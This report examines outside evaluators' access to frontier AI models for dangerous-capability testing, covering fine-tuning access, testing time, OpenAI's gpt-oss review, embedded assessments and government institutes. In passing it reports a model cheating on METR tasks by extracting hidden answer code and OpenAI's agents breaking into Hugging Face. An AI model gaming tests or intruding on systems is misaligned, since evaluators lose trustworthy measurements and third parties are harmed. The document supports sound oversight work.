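| Muse Spark (2026) | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | Helpful-only | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | UK AISI | Pre-release checkpoints | Not stated | Not stated | Full written reasoning, for alignment tests |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; helpful-only for some | No | 11–15 | Written reasoning; for UK AISI, safeguard prototypes and monitor design |
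| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Not stated | Not stated | Raw written reasoning; setup guide; questionnaire answers; internal incidents |

None of the 11 models in the table has a "yes" in the fine-tuning column. For eight, the developer's survey answer or the evaluator's own account indicates that outsiders could not fine-tune freely. For the other three, nobody has said whether they could. The table ends in June 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

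Where fine-tuning is "not stated", it may still have happened. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave some of the testing by CAISI and UK AISI as an example. A government institute could therefore have fine-tuned a closed model without any public record, and confidentiality agreements, which a later section covers, may prevent other evaluators from disclosing their work. A missing statement could equally mean that the developer refused to allow fine-tuning.

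Less information is available about developers other than the largest American companies. The institute found no public mention of outside testing of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's or Mistral's 2026 flagship models before release, and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied that it had commissioned none for its own.

### Working without fine-tuning

ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources on its own. The team couldn't train the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls this evaluation preliminary and gives its conclusion as "probably not yet". The report puts custom fine-tuning outside its scope.

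The team's leader, Beth Barnes, explained the workaround in a June 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*. The evaluators listed the mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove, such as made-up facts, and corrected them by hand as the model worked. Sometimes they had the model produce several next steps and picked the most promising. The model could not browse the web, so a person carried out its browsing commands. If it still failed with all this help, the team could be more confident that the problem was basic.

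Correcting a model's output by hand is a sensible substitute for fine-tuning for some purposes. It deals with refusals and obvious mistakes, and it can err on the side of caution, since a person may correct more than training would. But the evaluators had to guess which mistakes training would fix, and a person can't make up for a model's missing knowledge of virology without supplying the answer. Barnes called some of the corrections "hacks" and hoped that the team would do the fine-tuning in future.

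### Which versions evaluators received

OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4, an early one trained to follow instructions and the launch version, which had further training to make it helpful and harmless. The early version was more willing to help with harmful requests, but *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reports that the launch version completed a few more of the tasks related to autonomous replication. The difference was small and came from a pilot set of tasks. It still matters for choosing which checkpoint to test, because the further training was unrelated to replication yet seems to have made the model slightly better at it.

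Evaluators now often receive several versions of a model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested GPT-5 both with and without its safety measures. This seems to go beyond what was usual earlier that year. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed leading developers' safety disclosures and found that the developers rarely evaluated both versions and often published results too vague to help policymakers.

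The survey answers also make the access that developers gave look more alike than it was. OpenAI and Meta reported giving some evaluators a helpful-only model. Google DeepMind's highest level of access, for both Gemini models in the table, was an interface with the safety filters off. Switching off the filters does not remove refusals trained into the model. Without fine-tuning access, evaluators could not train those refusals away and would have had to get around them by prompting.

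The tested version may also differ from the released one. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its own final round of safety tests, and that the summary in the model card did not mention them. Changes this small probably have little effect on dangerous capabilities, but an outside evaluator cannot confirm that without testing the model again.

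METR (2026) had some of the best access in the table when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also shared internal benchmark scores and incidents of misbehaviour. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if those attempts were discarded.

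METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based largely on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the general trend in AI capabilities. METR might have got a clearer result by training the model to solve the tasks as intended and then measuring again, but it doesn't say whether it had that option.

### Documented fine-tuning of closed models

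Few cases of outsiders fine-tuning a closed frontier model are publicly documented, and the clearest involve commercial services. Charnock and colleagues list supervised fine-tuning on custom datasets among the kinds of access companies have granted, but their example is a method OpenAI made available to the public in 2023. They also mention GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service. Outside researchers have used such services for safety work, including the experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples undid GPT-3.5's safeguards.

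Evaluators can't use a public fine-tuning service to test a model before its release, because the service opens only after the model is on sale, if at all. The developer may also screen the training data for the material the evaluator wants to use. None of the reports used for the table describes an outsider fine-tuning a closed model on a dangerous subject before its release, but there may be cases that neither the developer nor the evaluator has published, particularly at government institutes.

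OpenAI invited outsiders to review its fine-tuning of the open-weight gpt-oss rather than repeat it (see the next section). It said that few outsiders have the infrastructure and expertise to do the fine-tuning themselves. That reason is much weaker for supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, which could run on the developer's own servers.

Charnock and colleagues give a fuller list of what companies have and have not provided. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each let outsiders choose between some of the methods a model uses to pick its next word. Companies have sometimes revealed the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than the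 lowest access level requires, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues describe AL2, the level of access that includes fine-tuning, as the current state of the art, but they assemble it from separate cases in which different companies gave evaluators different kinds of access in different years. They do not identify an evaluator who had all of this access at once, though the cases show that each part is technically feasible. They also warn that actual access may have been better than they could tell, because they relied on public information.

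Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most tests. But xAI, the developer of Grok, told the Future of Life Institute that an evaluator had more than five weeks with Grok 4, which conflicts with that finding. xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't confirm this with them. Google DeepMind's answer for Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks, which could be more or less than 20 business days.

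### How far the time goes

UK AISI has published the most detailed account of how long tests take. In its 2024 post asking for helpful-only models and fine-tuning access, UK AISI also described three tiers of testing. The later tiers are reserved for models that look worrying in the earlier ones. UK AISI described this system as its ideal end state and said it was still a work in progress.

The first tier consists of light, automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality assurance and reporting. If the results suggest a relevant jump in capability, the second tier adds elicitation hand-designed for the model, new attacks on its safeguards and some testing by subject experts, which takes another one to two weeks. The third tier, for large jumps or worrying second-tier results, involves full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials of whether people do a task better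 with the model's help. It can take several weeks. Testing a model through all three tiers would probably take a month or more.

UK AISI lists fine-tuning among its elicitation methods but does not assign it to a tier. Fine-tuning is bespoke work, so it most likely belongs in the second or third tier. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time for the automated tests of the first tier but little more.

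An invented schedule, in working days, shows how much time fine-tuning would add. It compares two teams that want to train a model on virology by supervised fine-tuning, using a developer's interface that works from the first day. One team arrives with its training data ready, and the other has to create it from scratch.

| Step | Data ready | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and check training examples | 1 | 8 |
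| Set up, and test the model before training | 2 | 2 |
| Train the model | 1 | 1 |
| Check the training run for faults | 1 | 1 |
| Test on fresh questions | 2 | 2 |
| Improve the data, then train, check and test again | 4 | 4 |
| Write and review the report | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 22 |

With 5 days, the team with its data ready would finish checking its first training run on the last afternoon and have no time to test the result. The other team would still be collecting examples. With 20 days, the prepared team would have 5 days left, enough for a third round of training. The unprepared team would need 22 days, so it would probably drop its second round and finish in 18.

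The most common range in the table, 11 to 15 days, is workable only for the prepared team. The team just finishes in 15 days, but with 11 it has to skip the second round. Losing that round is serious because a single failed run may only mean that the data was poor. The schedule is also optimistic, since reinforcement learning or a test that requires tools would take longer to prepare.

Evaluators can do some of this work before they get access to the model. UK AISI designs and reviews its tests and drafts its report of the results in advance, leaving only the final prompts and settings for later. A team planning to fine-tune could also prepare its dataset early and rehearse the training on an open-weight model. Developers can help by giving evaluators other kinds of access too. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can see output probabilities needs fewer runs to get a statistically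 sound result.

Developers could also give outside testers access earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month, about seven months before the launch. For GPT-5.5, it told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests ended after staff across the company had started using the model. If a model is ready for broad use inside the company, a suitable version exists for outsiders to test, and giving them a few more weeks with it need not delay the release. The developer's staff would have more work, and the model might change during those weeks.

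### Whether developers run the test themselves

Fine-tuning by outside evaluators would matter less if developers did it thoroughly themselves and published the results. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Steven Adler searched the public evidence for tests of task-specific versions, which a developer trains to be as good as possible at one dangerous ability, such as designing a new bioweapon. Adler formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, according to Lawfare's author profile *Steven Adler*.

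Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and Adler could not tell from its published reports whether it was keeping the commitment. Adler argued that companies underestimate the risks their models could pose when they leave these versions untested. Readers of the post reasonably objected that nobody has built the most capable version of a model when it comes out, because users go on improving the software around it for months. No test before release can therefore find a model's maximum capability, but a developer can get closer to it with training than without. Another commenter, who had helped to start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled that everyone involved had expected fine-tuning to become part of it eventually.

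Later in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology and cyberattacks, which met the commitment for an open-weight model. There is little sign that developers have done the same with closed models. The Future of Life Institute lists the elicitation methods that nine developers reported for their flagship models as of mid-2026, and fine-tuning is one of the methods it looks for. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta include tools and extra computing time for the model to reason or make repeated attempts. Most of these companies also report using helpful-only or reduced-refusal versions, which need some training, but only to remove refusals. None of the nine entries mentions training on a dangerous subject.

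A developer may have done this work without reporting it. But a developer that relies on an inability argument has a strong reason to publish a rigorous test that its model passed, so the omission is slightly more informative here than in an evaluator's report. That reason is weaker when the developer already treats the model as highly capable, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity.

The institute found no mention of an independent review of the internal safety evaluations for any of the nine models, although an outsider could at least check how the developer tested.

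### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In 2026 some evaluators began to get a closer view of developers' work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal model, with raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements for embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

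The resources on offer go well beyond what evaluators of earlier models received. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi reproduces many of the terms, gives the details for each organisation:

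| Assessor | Subject | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, tools and compute | Four months, team of six |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from relevant checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and testing, monitoring records | Not stated |
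| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, tools and compute | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of model internals | Not stated |

Two of these arrangements appear to offer kinds of access that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January. Apollo Research will see training data, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of closed models, though mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The testing periods are also much longer. Four months is more than 80 working days and six weeks is 30, so either would be more than enough for the invented schedule.

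The published terms do not mention fine-tuning. METR may run "elicitation experiments", but its listed access to checkpoints is for sampling, which means collecting a model's outputs without changing its weights. Apollo Research and Transluce will have compute for independent testing, which they could use for a training run if OpenAI allows one. METR's October proposal would have settled whether it could fine-tune. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions, including the code used for training. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal.

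Critics have focused on other limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. These limits matter for fine-tuning too, because an evaluator setting up a training run on an unfamiliar system needs to ask the people who built it what usually goes wrong. UK AISI had requested regular technical discussions for a similar reason. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

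Even evaluators who work inside the company may not get enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones, they had two days at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

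The scope of the assessments is the greater obstacle to dangerous-capability fine-tuning. OpenAI has focused this first phase on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. An assessor might train a model as part of that work, for instance to find out whether it is hiding something. But none of the four is assigned to measure how much better a closed OpenAI model would become at biology or cyberattacks with further training.

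## The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss fine-tuning tests

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. It asked outside experts to criticise its methods, but they did none of the training. The case is still useful because OpenAI and one of the reviewers, METR, each published an account of what the reviewers saw, asked for and got.

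### What OpenAI trained the model to do

After removing the model's refusals, Wallace and colleagues focused its biology training on web browsing and on finding errors in laboratory protocols. Browsing had substantially improved earlier models' scores, and finding protocol errors was the skill in which the model was furthest behind experts.

For the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave it a terminal, standard hacking tools and a web browser, with websites containing solutions blocked. The trained model didn't use the browser in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%.

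Even $1 million, the low end of the imagined attacker's seven-figure budget, would buy 250,000 hours on an H100 chip at the $4 an hour used earlier for Evo 2. That is about an eighth of the 2.1 million hours it took to train gpt-oss-120b, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues don't say how much computing their own run used or how many steps it lasted, so readers can't tell whether the team pushed the model as hard as that attacker could.

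### How the trained model scored

OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts on four main tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
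| ProtocolQA (fixing errors in published protocols) | 42% (median expert); 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench (fixing errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and browsing. Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below the "High" threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In its model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss, OpenAI ranks o3 first on practical knowledge as well.

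Training made less difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the fine-tuned model finished three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and two ways of using repeated attempts, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

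OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject. The biology conclusion depends largely on the comparison with o3, which is reassuring only if o3 was itself safely below the threshold. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which has only 108 questions. OpenAI later added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scores below the experts, but the two tests measure much the same skill.

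OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to see whether releasing it would make new biological capabilities publicly available. On most tests, at least one of these models came close to gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune them or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which is the safer error here. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open models past the threshold without any one release appearing significant in such comparisons.

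### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. The reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

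The o4-mini trial is one of the few known cases of a developer fine-tuning a closed model on dangerous subjects. Wallace and colleagues published biology scores for a version of o4-mini with its refusals removed, but not for the version with the full training.

Because the reviewers examined a trial run, OpenAI could still change its method before the final run on gpt-oss. But they had to judge the method by its results on a different model. METR's list of what it received includes no transcripts from the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and METR assessed OpenAI's response from the published paper and the company's explanations.

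SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss directly, using automated biology tests, design tasks and manual red-teaming. On four of the automated tests, the model scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio judged it less reliable than o3 overall. This testing gave an outside evaluator access to a model trained for dangerous work, though OpenAI had chosen the training. DeepSeek R1 was the only rival open model in SecureBio's comparison, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late. OpenAI tested those two on its own.

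OpenAI required the reviewers' recommendations to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. The 14-day limit applied to the proposed work, not to the reviewers' time, but it discouraged some of the most useful proposals. For example, virologists hired to write a large new training set would struggle to finish it in under three weeks.

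OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. Nor did it ask about better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited recommendations on mitigations.

### METR's 17 recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and classed 6 as urgent. It later counted how many OpenAI had carried out and published the results in a post. METR cleared the post with OpenAI and removed one passage at the company's request. The last row adds up METR's figures.

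| Category | Urgent recommendations implemented | All recommendations implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluation | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

Several of the urgent items concerned ProtocolQA, because the assessment relied heavily on it. METR asked for robustness checks, and OpenAI fixed a problem that had inflated scores and re-ran every model. METR also wanted training data that more closely resembled the test, so OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors. In the other urgent items on elicitation, METR asked OpenAI to show how scores changed with more computing at test time, to state what resources it assumed an attacker had, and to separate refusals from real failures.

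OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17 recommendations, one more than METR's table shows. The difference is probably the sixth urgent recommendation, a request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI lists it as implemented, while METR lists it as only partially addressed.

The totals for all the reviewers are harder to reconcile. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. If 17 came from METR, the other two reviewers made 5. Even if all 5 were urgent, adding METR's 6 gives only 11 urgent items. OpenAI may have counted urgency differently or merged overlapping suggestions. The mismatch is small, but outsiders can't resolve it because nobody has published the full list.

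OpenAI explained why it rejected three urgent recommendations. One reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold decision because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the other tests missed. Another recommendation was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this in some evaluations and expected little gain from doing it in the rest. This prediction about elicitation may be right, but someone with access to the model could have checked it.

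### The missing criteria for "High"

OpenAI only partly met METR's request to say what results would lead it to classify a model as High, for example which expert baselines the model would have to beat, and to explain why. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence, and it explained why it used ProtocolQA.

METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them before seeing the results. It did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen or registered them. The model card calls the 36.4% expert score on TroubleshootingBench an indicative threshold, but readers don't know whether passing one such threshold would be enough, or how OpenAI would weigh a pass on one test against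 a failure on another.

This gap limits how much the rest of the review can establish. In the invented virology example, the developer announced in advance that 70% meant danger, so an evaluator who reached 74% had refuted the developer's claim. If an outsider had trained gpt-oss to beat the experts on ProtocolQA, OpenAI could still have said that its holistic judgement hadn't changed. Some flexibility is reasonable because a test can turn out to be faulty, as ProtocolQA did. METR suggested a workable compromise in which the developer regularly updates its thresholds but shares them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

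### What an independent run would have added

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes methodology review from replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests, and from open-ended assessment, in which they use their own methods. Methodology reviewers can judge whether a test measures the right thing and whether the results support the conclusion. The Forum accepts that they cannot catch implementation errors or problems that appear only when the test runs.

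Within those limits, METR's review clearly improved the method. METR identified training data that didn't match the test and reporting that mixed refusals with failures, and it pressed for the checks on ProtocolQA. OpenAI says the feedback changed its final training process, but it hasn't published scores from before and after the changes, so it isn't clear whether they brought out any more capability.

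An independent team could have tested OpenAI's explanation for the weak cybersecurity result. Wallace and colleagues attributed the result mostly to the model's general failings, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. Some of these sound like the "spurious" failures in METR's own elicitation guidelines, which a little training or better software might fix. A reviewer can suspect this from reading the transcripts, but has to train the model or rebuild its tools to measure how much the score would rise.

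Supervised fine-tuning was the obvious second check in biology, but Wallace and colleagues report trying it only for cybersecurity, using examples from another OpenAI model. A biology test using a few hundred protocol corrections written by experts would have been fairly cheap, and supervised fine-tuning has succeeded in experiments where reinforcement learning failed.

Restoring the missing biology data would have been more ambitious. OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of the model's original training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. It found that o4-mini, which was trained without the same cuts, did no better in biology, and suggested that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more of this material. But Wallace and colleagues also say that restoring the filtered documents might increase the model's capability, and they did not try it. Outsiders have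 since restored filtered knowledge cheaply in specialised protein models, though the result may not carry over to a language model of this size.

### The infrastructure argument

OpenAI argued in November 2025 that an independent fine-tuning attempt would probably have revealed little about the worst case because outsiders lack the infrastructure and expertise. It thought having outsiders check its claims was more productive than having them repeat similar work.

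Outsiders with weaker tools than OpenAI's would still have overturned its conclusion if they had pushed the model past the threshold. OpenAI could not know in advance that they would all fail, since they might have had better examples or noticed a mistake. Another failure would have added little, though, if OpenAI's best system had already failed.

Computing power is the easiest part of the shortage to fix. In February 2024, Amazon pledged $5 million in computing credits to the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, for developing ways to evaluate models. The credits were not meant for this kind of training, but $5 million is within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. A developer or cloud company could lend an evaluator enough computing power for a serious attempt.

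Lending evaluators chips would not give them OpenAI's reinforcement learning software or the people who know how to use it. A hosted training service, in which the evaluator uploads data and the provider runs the training, would supply some of both. One was available almost immediately, when Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* announced that customers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models on the company's SageMaker service. OpenAI could presumably have arranged something similar for its reviewers a few weeks earlier. This would probably have been enough for supervised fine-tuning on expert examples, but not for repeating OpenAI's training in which the model used a web browser.

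To test whether different choices led to a different answer, the reviewers could have chosen the data and the scoring while OpenAI's engineers ran the training on the company's own system. OpenAI would not have had to hand over its software or rely on the reviewers having their own. This would have required staff time and a second training run from OpenAI, and it would not have exposed a fault in the training system itself. OpenAI's argument is therefore a convincing reason not to expect outsiders to rebuild its experiment from scratch, but a much less convincing reason for them to do no training at all.

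The timing of the test also matters. Anyone could fine-tune gpt-oss after 5 August, but by then OpenAI could no longer withdraw the weights. The developer of a closed model controls access to it, and so can remove part of the obstacle to outside testing.

### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo

In October 2026, the French company Mistral, another open-weight developer, announced Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. It held back the weights until it had finished security tests, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reported that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would test a version with fewer restrictions before the release.

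*Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*, from the Czech outlet Computertrends, describes this version as having reduced moderation and extended cyber abilities. These testers could therefore work directly with a modified model, as SecureBio had with gpt-oss but METR had not. It isn't clear whether the extended abilities came from extra training, and there is no report of the testers training the model themselves or reviewing how Mistral had trained it.

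The testers may also have worked with a weaker model than the one Mistral released. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, attributes the final version's better scores to three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview. Mistral says the extra training improved coding and defensive cybersecurity, among other things. Finding and reproducing software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so tests of the preview might understate the risk from the final version.

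Mistral reported that its released model refused 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three public tests. Wallace and colleagues criticised this kind of evidence for open-weight models because an attacker can train the refusals away. Mistral also warned that the safeguards on its service do not automatically carry over when someone else runs the model. The refusal rate describes the model as released and does not show what it could do after fine-tuning.

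Computertrends reports that Mistral built Large 4 in the same environment for training and reinforcement learning that it offers customers through its Mistral Forge platform. If customers can use a developer's reinforcement learning tools, evaluators should be able to use them too, provided that the developer allows hazardous training data and supplies enough computing power. This access would remove much of the software problem that OpenAI described.

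Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Its licence allows users to fine-tune the model, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Early news coverage mentions no outside review of fine-tuning tests for dangerous capabilities. This is only weak evidence that there was no review, because the launch was recent and Amazon may have commissioned one that reporters did not cover.

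Ergo's size makes hosted training more important. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that the smallest version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run and the full-precision version needs 16. By comparison, gpt-oss-120b runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training a model takes considerably more hardware than running it, so few nonprofits could fine-tune Ergo on their own machines. An evaluator could instead rent the hardware through Amazon's SageMaker service, which supports fine-tuning Ergo, if Amazon's rules permit training on dangerous subjects.

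## Government institutes: secure facilities, voluntary access and political control

A government institute seems a better place than a nonprofit's office to train a model in virology or hacking. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now UK AISI, argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. It also called for the state to provide evaluations free of commercial pressure.

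### What governments can offer

Secret knowledge would help evaluators most by improving their training data, since fine-tuning on poor examples can leave much of a model's ability hidden. A government laboratory may hold better examples than a nonprofit can buy, such as unpublished work on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. Using these examples would bring an evaluator's data closer to a hostile state's.

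The tools the 2023 paper listed as ones the institute might build included secure ways to fine-tune models on sensitive data. UK AISI researchers have since fine-tuned models in their work on sandbagging and protein models. They had the weights in both cases, so this work doesn't show what the institute can do with a closed model.

Governments also have secure premises and staff with security clearance. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of government can take part (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

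Both institutes are publicly funded, so neither depends on fees from the companies it tests, but CAISI's budget is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller gap, with UK AISI receiving almost six times as much as CAISI. The attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could spend at least $1 million on computing. Matching that $1 million once would take a tenth of CAISI's annual allocation, unless the developer supplied the computing power.

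### What the agreements cover

Developers give both institutes access voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let CAISI's predecessor test new models before and after release, as SC Media reported. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships.

According to the announcement, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this doesn't establish that CAISI has a right to such models. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

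NIST's announcement does not mention fine-tuning or specify which checkpoints CAISI receives, how long it has them, or who decides what to publish. The agreements may cover all of this, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

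UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on 5 May. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes joint research on dangerous capability evaluations, safeguards and how chatbots behave in sensitive conversations. The article's opening suggests that Google and xAI had also agreed to testing by UK AISI, but the article gives terms only for Microsoft. AISI's website lists a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind but no agreement with xAI.

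These brief descriptions cover the research topics but not the evaluator's rights. UK AISI asked developers for fine-tuning access in 2024, but it isn't clear from the announcements whether Microsoft or Google DeepMind agreed. There is better evidence that UK AISI can test without safety filters, though this is not the same as having a helpful-only model. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that, as a trusted partner, the institute can switch off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

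### Political control and publication in the US

The White House has intervened in CAISI's leadership and publications several times in 2026. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

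Later in May, the Commerce Department took down the web page about the three new agreements without explanation. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said White House officials had ordered the removal. They also said officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work without addressing the order to stop publishing.

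Later reporting supports the claim that publication stopped, whoever gave the order. Members of Congress asked about it in August, and ABC News described the reports as still suspended in November. At least one assessment was an exception. In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking skill of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

By November the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

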